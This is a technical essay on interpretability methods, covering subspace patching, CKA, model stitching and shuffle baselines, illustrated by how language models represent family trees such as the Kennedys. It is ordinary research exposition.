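$$h' = h + \Pi(h_{\text{donor}} - h).$$

This gives $h'$ the donor's values inside the subspace and leaves everything else unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many kinds of patching assume that subspaces, not individual neurons, are the basic units of a network's representations. But patching a subspace can change a model's answers through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

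### When a patch creates its own effect

Suppose the activations for two families differ by $\delta$ along a direction $a$ that later layers ignore. Let $b$ be a perpendicular direction that later layers respond to but along which the two families don't differ. Replacing the whole vector changes it only along $a$, so the answer stays the same. Now suppose a researcher patches the single direction $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The change is

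$$(\delta a \cdot v)\,v = \tfrac{\delta}{2}(a + b).$$

The patch has moved the activation by $\delta/2$ along $b$, into a state that neither family would have produced. The answer can change as a result, which misleadingly suggests that the model uses $v$ to distinguish the families.

Patching $a$ and $b$ separately would reveal the problem, because neither patch changes the answer. Later layers ignore $a$, and the two families have the same value of $b$. Another control is to replace the full output of the component that contains the subspace, such as one MLP layer. If patching the subspace changes the answer but this larger replacement doesn't, the patch probably created the effect. This control is harder to interpret in the residual stream, because replacing a person's whole vector also transfers everything else the model has computed about them.

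The risk is greatest when researchers choose a subspace for its effect on the answers. The cone probe is trained only to fit the tree, which neither favours nor excludes directions like $b$. Repeating the experiment in five models makes a fluke less likely, but the same procedure could produce the same illusion in all five. The most convincing evidence for the cone would come from moving one person to a chosen point in the plane and finding that the model's answers about that person's ancestors change as the cone rule predicts, while its answers about everyone else stay the same.

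### Coordinates and separate links

The mosaic experiments suggested that models mostly store the stated links separately and combine them when needed, with family trees as a partial exception. The same model could also contain a cone, although the two look like opposites because a person's point in a cone already reflects all of their ancestors.

The model may store links while processing the family description and compute coordinates when it reaches the first person's name in the question. Qin and colleagues altered the vectors for the description, whereas Baek and colleagues, in the 2024 version, recorded activations at that name. By then, attention may already have retrieved the person's links and combined them into something like a location.

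The model may also need both, since a cone doesn't distinguish parents from grandparents and a separate link would be useful for naming someone's mother. Or the coordinates could be present but unused, like the day of the year in the date experiment. A patching effect that survived the controls above would rule out this last possibility.

A researcher could distinguish the others by describing two large families that differ in a single early link. Suppose Beth is Alice's daughter in one family and the daughter of Alice's sister Ruth in the other, and Beth has a daughter Carol in both. The researcher then replaces only Carol's cone coordinates in the first family with those from the second, using a probe that works on both.

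| How the model answers | Is Alice an ancestor of Carol? | Who is Carol's mother? |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | Yes | Beth |
| Coordinates for ancestry, links for parents | No | Beth |
| Coordinates for everything | No | No longer Beth |

The last row follows because Carol's point would now be among Ruth's descendants, while Beth's would still be among Alice's. Gemma-3-27B's answer about Beth and Carol failed in a similar way in one of the mosaics.

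## What it means for two models to represent a family alike

Most of the experiments so far looked inside one model at a time. The mosaics of Qin and colleagues had a similar pattern in every model that could do the task, but they show only how the models' answers respond to edits. Two models could respond the same way and still arrange the people's vectors quite differently.

Comparing the vectors directly is harder, because they can differ in number of dimensions and have no axes in common. Even two models of the same design lack common axes if their training started from different random weights. Researchers therefore have to choose which differences to ignore in any comparison.

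Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, formalize this choice. They count two sets of vectors as equivalent if some transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other, at least approximately. A rotated copy counts as the same if the group includes rotations, but not if the group only reorders the axes. Baek and colleagues ignore any difference that leaves a decoder's predictions unchanged, which can include far more than rotation.

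### Three measures

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the geometry of two sets of vectors. Let $X$ be a table with one row per person, containing that person's activation in the first model minus the average over all the people. Let $Y$ be the same for the second model. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

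where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. For each model, fill in a square table with the dot product of every pair of people, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each as one long vector. The tables have the same size however long the models' vectors are.

Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors doesn't change CKA, but stretching one axis more than another does change it. Baek and colleagues describe CKA as based on nearest neighbours, though the linear version uses every pair of people. CKA doesn't measure how either model uses the vectors, and pairs with large dot products dominate the score.

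The equivalence score, which Baek and colleagues also used on the toy networks, is the accuracy of one model's decoder on another model's vectors $\mathbf{E}$ after a trained map $f$. The almost affine map has the form

$$f(\mathbf{E}) = \mathbf{b} + C\mathbf{E} + \epsilon\,\mathbf{q}(\mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a shift, $C$ is a matrix, and $\mathbf{q}$ contains products of pairs of coordinates, each with its own trained coefficient. The small number $\epsilon$ is meant to keep this last part minor. The definition puts no limit on the coefficients inside $\mathbf{q}$, however, so a small $\epsilon$ does not by itself guarantee a small correction.

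This score is unaffected by differences that the map can undo or that the decoder doesn't use. For example, a decoder for ancestry won't reveal that two models represent marriage differently. The score can also differ depending on the direction of the map.

Model stitching applies the same idea to whole networks. A researcher cuts both networks, keeps the first $k$ layers of A and the last $l$ layers of B, and joins them with a map $T$:

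$$M = B_{\text{last } l} \circ T \circ A_{\text{first } k}.$$

The weights of A and B stay fixed, and training adjusts only $T$, which is usually affine. If $M$ does its task nearly as well as B, the two models count as similar at the cut. The equivalence score is a special case in which the second part is a decoder for family relations and the map may be slightly nonlinear. Stitching can miss any difference that doesn't affect performance on the scoring task.

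### Three people on a line

The measures can give different results, as in a hypothetical example with three models and three people: Joseph Kennedy, his son John and John's daughter Caroline. Model A places them on a horizontal line at positions 1, 2 and 3, and its decoder treats whoever is further left as the ancestor. Model B makes the line vertical and doubles the positions to 2, 4 and 6. Model C keeps the line horizontal but places them at 0, 1 and 10.

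When the people in each model lie on a line, linear CKA is just the squared correlation between their positions. For A and B, that is 1. For A and C, subtracting the averages gives $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(-3.67, -2.67, 6.33)$, and

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 60.67} \approx 0.82.$$

The equivalence score with A's ancestry decoder is perfect for both pairs, because an affine map can reverse B's line and halve it, and C's positions are already in the right order. The pair with C no longer scores perfectly if A's decoder has to identify parents, which it could do by checking whether the second person is between 0.5 and 1.5 units to the right of the first. Rescaling C can't bring both of its gaps, 1 and 9, into that range.

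| Compared with model A | CKA | Ancestor pairs correct | Parent pairs correct, affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: rotated and doubled | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| C: same order, new spacing | 0.82 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

A stitch would give the same results as the last two columns, because only A's decoder remains after the cut. Adding a quadratic term to the map would raise the 5 to a 6. The map $1 + 1.089x - 0.089x^2$ sends 0, 1 and 10 to 1, 2 and 3. Its quadratic coefficient looks small, but the quadratic term is large at Caroline's position, $x = 10$, where it equals −8.9.

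CKA can rank pairs of models in the opposite order to the equivalence score. Suppose a fourth model places the three people at 0, 9 and 10. It matches C on every ancestor, but their CKA is only 0.42. If a fifth model places them at 0, −1 and 10, John comes before his father, yet its CKA with C is 0.97. Caroline is so far from the other two people in both C and the fifth model that her position largely determines their score.

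CKA can still be the right measure. A low CKA is informative if a language model's later layers use distances, but not if they use only order. Nobody knows in advance which of these the later layers use for a family.

### What the Kennedy activations have in common

Baek and colleagues computed CKA between the Kennedy activations of different language models, layer by layer. Similarity tended to be higher in the early-middle layers, where they think models form semantic concepts, and between models of similar size. When they compared models at one third of their depth, they found some groups of similar models, and most of the Llama models resembled one another.

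They also compared the layers within each model. In most models, the layers fell largely into two blocks, and layers in the same block had similar representations. They interpret the first block as forming concepts and the second as predicting the next token.

The pattern across layers has some support from work on other text. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The two models' directions overlapped most in the middle layers.

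The choice of measure can affect such patterns, though. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) reports that a layer in one model tends to resemble the layers at a similar depth in another. This appears as a diagonal in a table comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other. The paper lists Baek's 2024 work, apparently the genealogy study, among the studies whose measure did not reveal the diagonal.

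High CKA on these activations need not come from kinship. Baek and colleagues recorded them at the last token of a person's name, and several Kennedys share a surname or a first name. Two models could both give similar vectors to people with similar names, which would raise CKA even if neither model encoded how those people were related. CKA also tends to be inflated when there are few people and many dimensions. The Llama models may form a block because they come from one developer and are likely to share much of their design and training data.

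A single score for a whole family also hides which people the models agree about. Two models might represent John F. Kennedy almost identically and an obscure cousin quite differently. Saha and colleagues address this by rotating every model's vectors into a shared space, which they do by repeatedly solving

$$\min_{R} \lVert X R - M \rVert_F$$

for each model, where $R$ may only rotate or reflect and $M$ is the current average of all the models. They can then score each input by how closely the models agree about it.

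After this alignment, they took 300 inputs not used to fit the rotations and checked whether each input's vector in one language model was closest to the same input's vector in another. It was 97 percent of the time for Llama3-8B and 55 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.33 percent by chance. Rotations can't stretch the vectors, so this test is more demanding than one that allows any affine map. But matching inputs only requires the models to distinguish them in compatible ways, and differences in wording could be enough for that. Applied to a family, the method would give each person a score, which one could compare with how well the models answer questions about that person.

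### Joining two language models

Baek and colleagues also stitched pairs of language models together. They used OPT models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion weights, Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For these experiments they set $\epsilon$ to zero, so the maps had no quadratic term.

They trained each map to predict the next token in the Pile, a large collection of general text, and measured the loss on 2,000 random samples from its test set. Models from different families can divide text into tokens differently, so in those cases the target was the first token of the remaining text as the second model would divide it.

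Stitching worked across a range of cutting points, though the loss was somewhat higher than that of the original models. A model made by joining the first 60 percent of Mistral to the last 40 percent of Llama produced the sentence "We are still working on the Homecoming planning and need your help." *Investigating Representation Universality* keeps this experiment and scores each pair by how much the loss rises relative to the original.

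The results varied more when the two models were cut at different depths. The embedding layer, which gives each token its initial vector, was extremely hard to stitch to any other part of a model. Middle layers could be stitched to many places, but performance got worse when the receiving layers came late in the other model. A middle layer could also feed a very early one. For example, the first 16 layers of Pythia-410M could be connected to Pythia-1.4B from layer 2 onwards.

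Baek and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes and designs may go through similar stages. They attribute the failure at the embedding layer to drastic changes in the first few layers, where token vectors become concept vectors.

The amount of information available may explain much of the same pattern. An initial vector contains no information about the surrounding text, and a map applied to one token at a time can't add any. A receiving model that starts at layer 10 also skips the attention in all its earlier layers. In the opposite case, the receiving model has nearly all its layers left and can redo most of the computation if the map recovers each token's identity. Baek and colleagues take the success of that stitch to mean that middle layers still contain some information about individual tokens. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the two models form the same concepts.

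More importantly for this subject, neither the training nor the scoring was specific to families. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on knowing who is related to whom, and the stitched model does so badly on those tokens that its loss there rises by 10. Its average loss would rise by only 0.0001, which is far too little to notice, so the stitched models could have lost every fact about the Kennedys and still passed the test.

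A model can write a plausible sentence without recalling the facts correctly, so plausibility is not a test of recall. In one published text sample, a stitch of two Pythia models produced a grammatical sentence that described functional magnetic resonance imaging as producing images of the heart, although the technique normally measures brain activity. Small models make such mistakes without stitching, so the sample doesn't show that the stitch caused the error.

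A kinship version of the experiment would train the map on text that doesn't mention the Kennedys, then ask the stitched model about them. If Pythia's vector for Caroline, once mapped, led the second model to name her father, the two models would have to store that fact in compatible ways. This follows only if the second model can't work out the answer from her name alone, so the cut in that model would have to come after the layers that normally retrieve the fact.

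*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) comes closer to testing specific content. It trains affine maps between models in the same family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma-2) and uses them to transfer probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change a model's output. Starting from a small model's sparse autoencoder reduced the computation needed to train one for a larger model by up to half. The paper concludes that these results support "weak universality". A probe for generation or ancestry could be transferred in the same way, and its accuracy in the second model would be better evidence about kinship than the loss on general text.

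### Successful stitches between unlike networks

A stitch can succeed between networks that compute different things. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognize grey handwritten digits and another to recognize plain patches of colour. They then fed colour patches to the second network and trained a stitch into the first, so that red, for example, was classified as a particular digit. The digit network scored 99.0 percent on its own task. The stitched network scored 100 percent on the colours wherever they cut the networks, although the images contained no digits.

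Stitching even worked without a first network. The researchers generated ten random vectors, scattered artificial examples around each, and stitched these clusters of noise into image classifiers. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy was below 5 percent when the noise entered at either of the two earliest points and at least 96 percent at every later one. The classifier's accuracy on its own photographs was 76 percent. In another test, the researchers successfully fed a network that recognized ten kinds of photograph into the last layer of a network trained on birdsong.

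Smith and colleagues think this worked mainly because the vectors were well clustered. A linear map only has to send each cluster to a place that the second network associates with the desired answer. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around the ten centres, which supports this explanation.

A failure to stitch two networks together is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues could not stitch an ImageNet network trained on images with misleading textures into an ordinary one to the standard they had set. There may be no suitable linear map, or training may not have found it. The first network's weaker performance on its own task may also have contributed.

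These experiments used images and spectrograms, and most involved only ten classes. Predicting ordinary text is much harder to fake, because the second model must choose among tens of thousands of tokens in constantly changing contexts. A map between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B has about 17 million weights, which is many, but too few to store a table of answers for the Pile. This objection therefore probably applies less to the stitches between language models than to the image classifiers.

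The equivalence score for a family is more vulnerable to overfitting because the map has only a few dozen points to place. The score may therefore reflect the map's flexibility rather than any similarity between the models. A cone probe can fit a single family too easily for the same reason.

### Stricter stitches

One response is to change what the map is trained to do. Balogh and Jelasity, in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, question the usual practice of training it on the task and propose direct matching. This trains $T$ to reproduce the second model's own activations,

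$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \lVert T(A(x)) - B(x) \rVert,$$

where $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ are the two models' activations at the cut for the same input $x$. Direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalizes differences that B's later layers ignore.

Direct matching isn't a complete solution either. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that it also gave high scores to image classifiers that relied on different cues, at least when they cut the networks at a late layer. One of their classifiers was trained on ordinary small photographs. Another was trained on photographs in which one coloured pixel revealed the class, and it did little better than chance without that pixel.

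To fix this, they start from random noise for each training image and adjust it until the first network gives it almost the same activation as the original. They train the stitch on these substitutes and test it on real images. If both networks rely on the same features, the second network should also respond similarly to the substitute and the original. If the first network depends on only one pixel, the substitute can be noise everywhere else and will contain little that the second network can recognize.

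With this change, similarity between the ordinary classifier and the pixel classifier quickly fell to chance. It fell less for two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The method works only if the second network's own activations or predictions guide the stitch's training. Training on correct labels alone still gave misleadingly high scores. Baek and colleagues trained their stitches on the actual next tokens in the Pile, the language-model counterpart of correct labels.

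Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that no independent standard exists for how similar two networks are. A simple version of their test for a family could take two relatives whom the first model barely distinguishes, such as two sisters, and check whether the second model also gives them nearly the same vector. If their vectors in the second model are far apart, the two models differ in what they record about the family, even if a model stitched from the two answers every question about ancestry correctly.

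### The same answers from different vectors

Networks can also do the same thing with different representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in two-layer linear networks, where they could work out the possibilities exactly. Such a network computes $W_2 W_1 x$, and its representation of the input $x$ is $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

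$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 A^{-1})(A W_1)x.$$

The network on the right gives identical answers, but its representation is $Ah$. If $A$ stretches one axis a hundredfold, CKA between the two networks can be low. An affine stitch would undo the stretch and give a perfect score. Braun and colleagues also show the reverse, that networks with similar representations can compute different functions. A simple example is two networks with identical first layers and different second layers.

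Robustness to noise in the weights restricted which representations their networks could adopt, but neither good generalization nor robustness to noise in the input forced a particular one. The stretched network suggests a possible reason. If $A$ instead shrinks an axis to a thousandth of its length, the second layer has to multiply that axis by a thousand, which also multiplies any small error in the first layer's weights along it by a thousand.

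Findings from image networks complicate the starvation hypothesis of Baek and colleagues, in which pressure to generalize makes models represent a family alike. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found that image networks with different designs were less alike than common measures suggested, once the comparison was restricted to the features each network used. The more the networks resisted adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause mistakes, the more alike they were. If language models do converge on one way of representing a family, some form of robustness could be part of the reason, but none of these experiments tested that on kinship.

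## Whether the likeness exceeds chance

A flexible map can make unrelated sets of vectors agree, so an equivalence score means little without the score for random vectors. Baek and colleagues (2024) compared the two for the Kennedy family and report that Llama-3.1-70B's representations are "more universal than random embeddings", both when the model recalls the family relations from training and when the prompt states them. This is the paper's only scored comparison between a language model and the toy networks, reported in one sentence and one set of histograms.

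### The random-embedding experiment

For the recalled family, Baek and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to recall the Kennedy family tree and then asked whether one person had a given relation to another. They wanted to compare only people whose relations the model could recall, so they pruned the tree first. They started from the founder and worked down one generation at a time, asking the model about each new person's relation to everyone already on the list. They added the person if the model correctly answered every question whose answer was "yes" and more than 80 percent of all the questions.

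Both conditions are needed because a model that always answers "no" can pass the 80 percent test, and one that always answers "yes" never misses a true relation.

They then reduced the activations for the remaining people to their first ten principal components. They trained an almost affine map from these components to a toy network's embedding and measured how accurately the toy network's decoder answered. They did the same with a family stated in the prompt, whose tree had the same shape as the Kennedys', and with random embeddings. The decoder answered more accurately with the language model's representations than with the random embeddings.

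Baek and colleagues don't report how many people remained after pruning, quantify the gap between the histograms, or say whether they tested the map on people left out of its training. The abstract of the revised version, *Investigating Representation Universality*, doesn't mention random embeddings.

The histograms may look more conclusive than they are. Each presumably collects scores from many toy networks, but all the scores for recalled relations come from one language model and one family. If something about the Kennedy vectors happened to suit the map, it would raise all of those scores.

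Even a map that sends everyone to the same point scores 84 percent in the balanced tree of 15, because the reference decoder then answers "no" to every question about ancestry. Averaging the accuracy on ancestor pairs with the accuracy on all other pairs would lower this baseline to 50 percent and make the scores easier to interpret.

### How many people a map can place

The missing number of people matters because it determines how hard the task was. An affine map from ten components to a plane computes each coordinate as

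$$y = b + c_1x_1 + \cdots + c_{10}x_{10}.$$

That is 11 adjustable numbers per coordinate, or 22 for the plane. Eleven people give 11 equations for each coordinate. If their vectors are in general position, so that no equation depends on the others, these equations have a solution for any target positions. With 11 people or fewer, noise can therefore reproduce a toy network's embedding exactly.

The quadratic part of an almost affine map adds 10 squares and 45 products of two different components to each coordinate. The map then has 132 adjustable numbers in total, enough to place 66 people anywhere. A toy embedding with more than two dimensions wouldn't make this harder, because each extra coordinate adds its own adjustable numbers.

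A least-squares fit still matches noise fairly well beyond these limits. With $n$ people and $k$ coefficients besides the shift, it explains on average $k/(n-1)$ of the variation in an unrelated coordinate, as long as $k$ is below $n-1$.

| People | Explained by chance, affine map | Explained by chance, with all quadratic terms |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 71% | 100% |
| 30 | 34% | 100% |
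| 66 | 15% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 66% |

If the pruned tree had at most 66 people, and Baek and colleagues scored the map on the people used to train it, the random embeddings could have done as well as the toy network's own. They evidently didn't, so the map can't have used all its freedom to fit them. The small factor $\epsilon$ may have limited the quadratic part, or training may have ended before it found the solution. In either case, part of the gap could arise because training fits a map more easily to one kind of vector than the other, for example if the activations and the random embeddings differed in scale.

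Reducing the activations to ten components was still a useful safeguard, because an affine map from all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream could fit any arrangement of 4,097 people.

A cone requires only the right order of people along each coordinate, not their exact positions. The affine map can place 11 people freely, but not 12. The vectors of 12 people satisfy an equation $\sum_i a_i x_i = 0$, in which the weights $a_i$ add up to zero, so their new positions along a coordinate must satisfy $\sum_i a_i y_i = 0$. An order is impossible only if the running totals of the weights, taken in that order and leaving out the final total, which is always zero, all have the same sign. The totals are all positive in one twelfth of orders and all negative in another twelfth, so the map can produce the remaining five sixths.

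The tree doesn't require one particular order either. In the balanced tree of 15, swapping left and right below any of the seven parents gives another valid cone, so 128 pairs of orders would score perfectly.

Testing the map on people left out of its training would solve most of this. Leaving out only some of the questions isn't enough. A tree of 15 people has 210 ordered pairs but only 15 vectors, so each person would still appear in many training questions. A researcher could instead leave out Caroline, fit the map to everyone else, and then test the toy decoder only on pairs that include her. If her vector is random, it contains no information about her place in the family, however well the map fits her relatives.

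### Why noise can score 0.99 on CKA

CKA doesn't train a map, but its score for noise can be even more misleading. Suppose each of $n$ people gets $p$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product of one person's numbers with themselves is about $p$. The dot product of two different people's numbers is typically about $\sqrt{p}$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.

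When $p$ is large, the table of dot products therefore has big numbers on its diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and so does the table for any other set of random vectors. The squared entries of each table add up to about $np^2$ on the diagonal and $n^2p$ off it, while the two tables have only the diagonal part in common. This gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{p+n}.$$

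With 30 people and 4,096 features, noise alone gives a likeness score of 0.99. Lowering that to 0.01 would take about 400,000 people.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a nearly identical formula that also covers vectors of different lengths. The paper compares a random 1,024-by-1,024 table with random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that uncorrected CKA will rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 as the second table gets wider. It did rise with width, while a corrected version stayed near zero. The correction leaves out the diagonals, where the false similarity comes from, and adjusts the centering to match.

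Real activations inflate CKA less than random numbers do, because they vary mostly in a few directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, measure the effective number of directions by the participation ratio,

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If 20 directions share the variance equally, $\gamma$ is 20. If one direction has 90 percent of the variance and another has the rest, $\gamma$ is only 1.2. Repeating the argument above with unequal variances gives a chance score of $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$, so 30 people whose vectors have a $\gamma$ of 20 would score 0.40 by chance.

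Random vectors are therefore too high a baseline for CKA. Two language models that represent a family in substantially similar ways could score 0.7, which is still below the 0.99 for random vectors.

Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at the same pictures, and their results show why a corrected score helps. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for correctly matched recordings than for recordings in shuffled order. The corrected score was zero for the shuffled recordings and positive for the matched ones in several visual areas. They suggest that the uncorrected score picks up some general structure in brain recordings. The chance formula gives a simpler explanation, since shuffling changes neither $\gamma$ nor $n$.

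Baek and colleagues don't mention correcting the CKA scores they computed for the Kennedys. Width alone can't explain the two blocks of similar layers they found within most models, because every layer of a model has the same width and they used the same people throughout. But $\gamma$ can differ between layers, and the chance score rises with $\gamma$. The layers in a block could therefore look more alike than they are if their activations are widely spread.

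The usual correction makes scores too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. Under Chun and colleagues' formula, two perfectly matched populations with a $\gamma$ of 300 would score about 0.40 if researchers recorded 200 neurons from each. This is a bigger problem for brains than for language models, because researchers can record every number in a model's residual stream.

### Shuffling the family

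A better baseline keeps the real activations but shuffles them among the people in the family tree. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes this for any similarity measure. For example, Joseph's activation might go to Caroline, and Caroline's to Robert. The vectors keep their lengths and spread but no longer match the family's structure.

In their experiments, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data 200 times and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

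$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the threshold is 0.92 and the real family scores 0.96, the calibrated score is 0.5. For the equivalence score, a researcher would have to train a new map after every shuffle, because otherwise the baseline would not account for the map's flexibility.

The method changed the result of a well-known test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks come to represent the world more alike as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, on 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size.

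A measure of whether models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85. The agreement expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, regardless of the models' width. That is 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, but 17 percent for 5 neighbours in a family of 30. Nearest neighbours are also a poor guide to ancestry, because two cone embeddings can both represent ancestry perfectly and still disagree about who is closest to whom.

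Searching through layers adds another source of chance agreement. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best score among them will be high even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffle the data repeatedly, applying the same shuffle to every layer of a model each time, and compare the real best score with the best score from each shuffle. A researcher who looks for the layer where a family most resembles a cone should do the same.

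### What a name gives away

Even a full shuffle can't rule out that the likeness comes from people's names. Names often indicate a person's sex, surname and era, all of which can follow the family tree. Random vectors contain none of this information, and shuffling people across the whole tree destroys its match with the family.

Baek and colleagues found that language models often encode gender as their top principal component and some information about generation in the next few. They count this as further support for universality, because the toy networks also encoded both. But a model can tell from the names "Caroline" and "Joseph" which person is the woman without knowing anything about the Kennedys. First names also give some indication of generation, because they go in and out of fashion. Surnames distinguish some branches of the family, since Eunice Kennedy's children are Shrivers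 while her brothers' children are Kennedys.

In the balanced tree of 15, suppose the names indicate only each person's generation and which of the founder's two children heads their branch. A simple rule would then count one person as an ancestor of another if the first is the founder or belongs to an earlier generation of the same branch. This rule includes all 34 ancestor pairs and wrongly adds 8, so it is right for 202 of the 210 pairs, or 96 percent. But it doesn't determine the parent of anyone in the youngest generation. The information it uses also fits in a plane, with everyone of the same branch and generation at one point.

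Names also sort people into clusters, and Smith and colleagues showed that a stitch can succeed even with clusters of random noise. So activations that cluster by surname and sex might fit a toy network better than unclustered random embeddings do, even if the activations don't encode descent. Jones and colleagues point out that common measures overestimate the similarity of two networks when the data points are correlated, as relatives with the same surname are likely to be.

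A restricted shuffle can control for much of this, and Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data require one. For the Kennedys, it would swap activations only between people of the same sex, surname and generation. John, Robert and Edward Kennedy could swap places, which would give Caroline the wrong father but leave every clue in the names intact. If the real arrangement still scored higher than the shuffled ones, the activations would have to contain more specific information about who descends from whom.

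This test can show less when the family is small, because with too few distinct arrangements even a perfect match could be due to chance. Three brothers can be put in only six orders, and swapping two childless siblings changes no answer about ancestry.

This problem is less serious for the family stated in the prompt. The example prompt uses single first names such as Paul and Eric, and if a researcher assigns names at random, sex and era won't vary systematically with position in the tree. The researcher can also describe a second family with the same names in different positions and test whether a map trained on the first family works on the second. If Paul's vector reflected only his name, the map would put him in the position he held in the first family.

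Blending could still pass that test, because the second prompt also puts different names next to each other. A suitable baseline for a stated family would give each person a random vector, then blend it with the vectors of the parents and children named in the same statements. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* uses this kind of baseline for words on a grid.

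### Which baseline to use

Another control is to run the same prompts through an untrained model, which has the same design as the real one but random weights. People whose names share tokens can get similar vectors even in this model, so its score estimates how much of the real model's score comes from spelling and word order.

A control task measures how much a probe can memorize. The researcher trains the same probe to predict an arbitrary label, such as a coin flip for each person. If the probe learns the coin flips as well as it learns each person's generation, its accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the activations encode generation.

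| Baseline | Explanation it helps exclude | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | A map flexible enough to fit noise | Names, and differences in scale or spread |
| Shuffled positions in the tree | Flexibility, scale and spread | Names whose sex, surname or era follows the tree |
| Shuffles within sex, surname and generation | Those clues in the names | Other facts that close relatives share, such as where they lived |
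| Untrained model | Spelling and word order | General knowledge about names |
| Same names in another stated tree | Fixed properties of the names | Blending and order of mention |
| Control task | Memorization by the probe | Any real property that follows the tree |

The strongest comparison for recalled relations would use a model that knows names in general but hasn't learned the family. Kim and colleagues came close to this with a thousand invented families. Their probe worked on a model that could infer missing parents and failed on another that had learned the same training facts. For the Kennedys, a researcher could use a checkpoint from early in a model's training, when it can tell men's names from women's but can't yet answer questions about who descends from whom. If that checkpoint matched the toy networks as well as the finished model did, knowledge of the Kennedy family wouldn't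 be needed to explain the match.

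## Recalled and stated kinship compared

The abstract of the 2024 paper by Baek and colleagues lists three settings in which networks learn "equivalent representations": toy networks, families that a language model learned in training, and families stated in its prompt. The text gives no measurement of recalled families against stated ones. The claim that those two are alike therefore rests on an argument that goes through the toy networks:

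1. Llama-3.1-70B's vectors for the Kennedys, whom it recalls, resemble a toy network's embedding.
2. Its vectors for a family stated in the prompt also resemble a toy network's embedding.
3. Both resemblances are greater than random embeddings would show.
4. So the recalled family and the stated family resemble each other.

Fewer than half of the toy networks that learned the Kennedy tree passed the test for a cone. This weakens the premise about the Kennedys, which depends on toy networks having one arrangement for that family. The premise about stated families has better support. In the later version of the paper, Baek, Li and Tegmark report that they found a tree-like subspace for stated families in five models and changed the models' answers by patching it.

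Random embeddings are a weak baseline, and the results for the two families could beat it for different reasons. The Kennedy result could come from clues in the names, and the result for the stated family could come from the order and grouping of names in the prompt.

### Two things that resemble a third

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can each resemble a third in different respects. For example, a toy network might give each person in the balanced tree of 15 people two coordinates of equal variance, one for their generation and one for which of the founder's two children heads their branch. If the language model's recalled vectors contained only the generation and its stated vectors contained only the branch, each set would have a CKA of 0.71 with the toy embedding, but their CKA with each other would be 0.

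The equivalence score has the same problem. In this example, both sets of vectors distinguish the founder from everyone else. An almost affine map followed by the cone decoder could therefore answer every question about the founder correctly and answer "no" to the rest. That would give 190 correct answers out of 210 for each set, or 90 percent. Always answering "no" would give 84 percent.

Higher scores leave less room for this. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so if both sets score $s$ against the toy embedding, then

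$$\text{CKA}(\text{recalled}, \text{stated}) \geq 2s^2 - 1.$$

If two of the scores are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62, but two scores of 0.7 set no useful minimum for the third. Baek and colleagues plotted equivalence scores, which have no equally simple rule.

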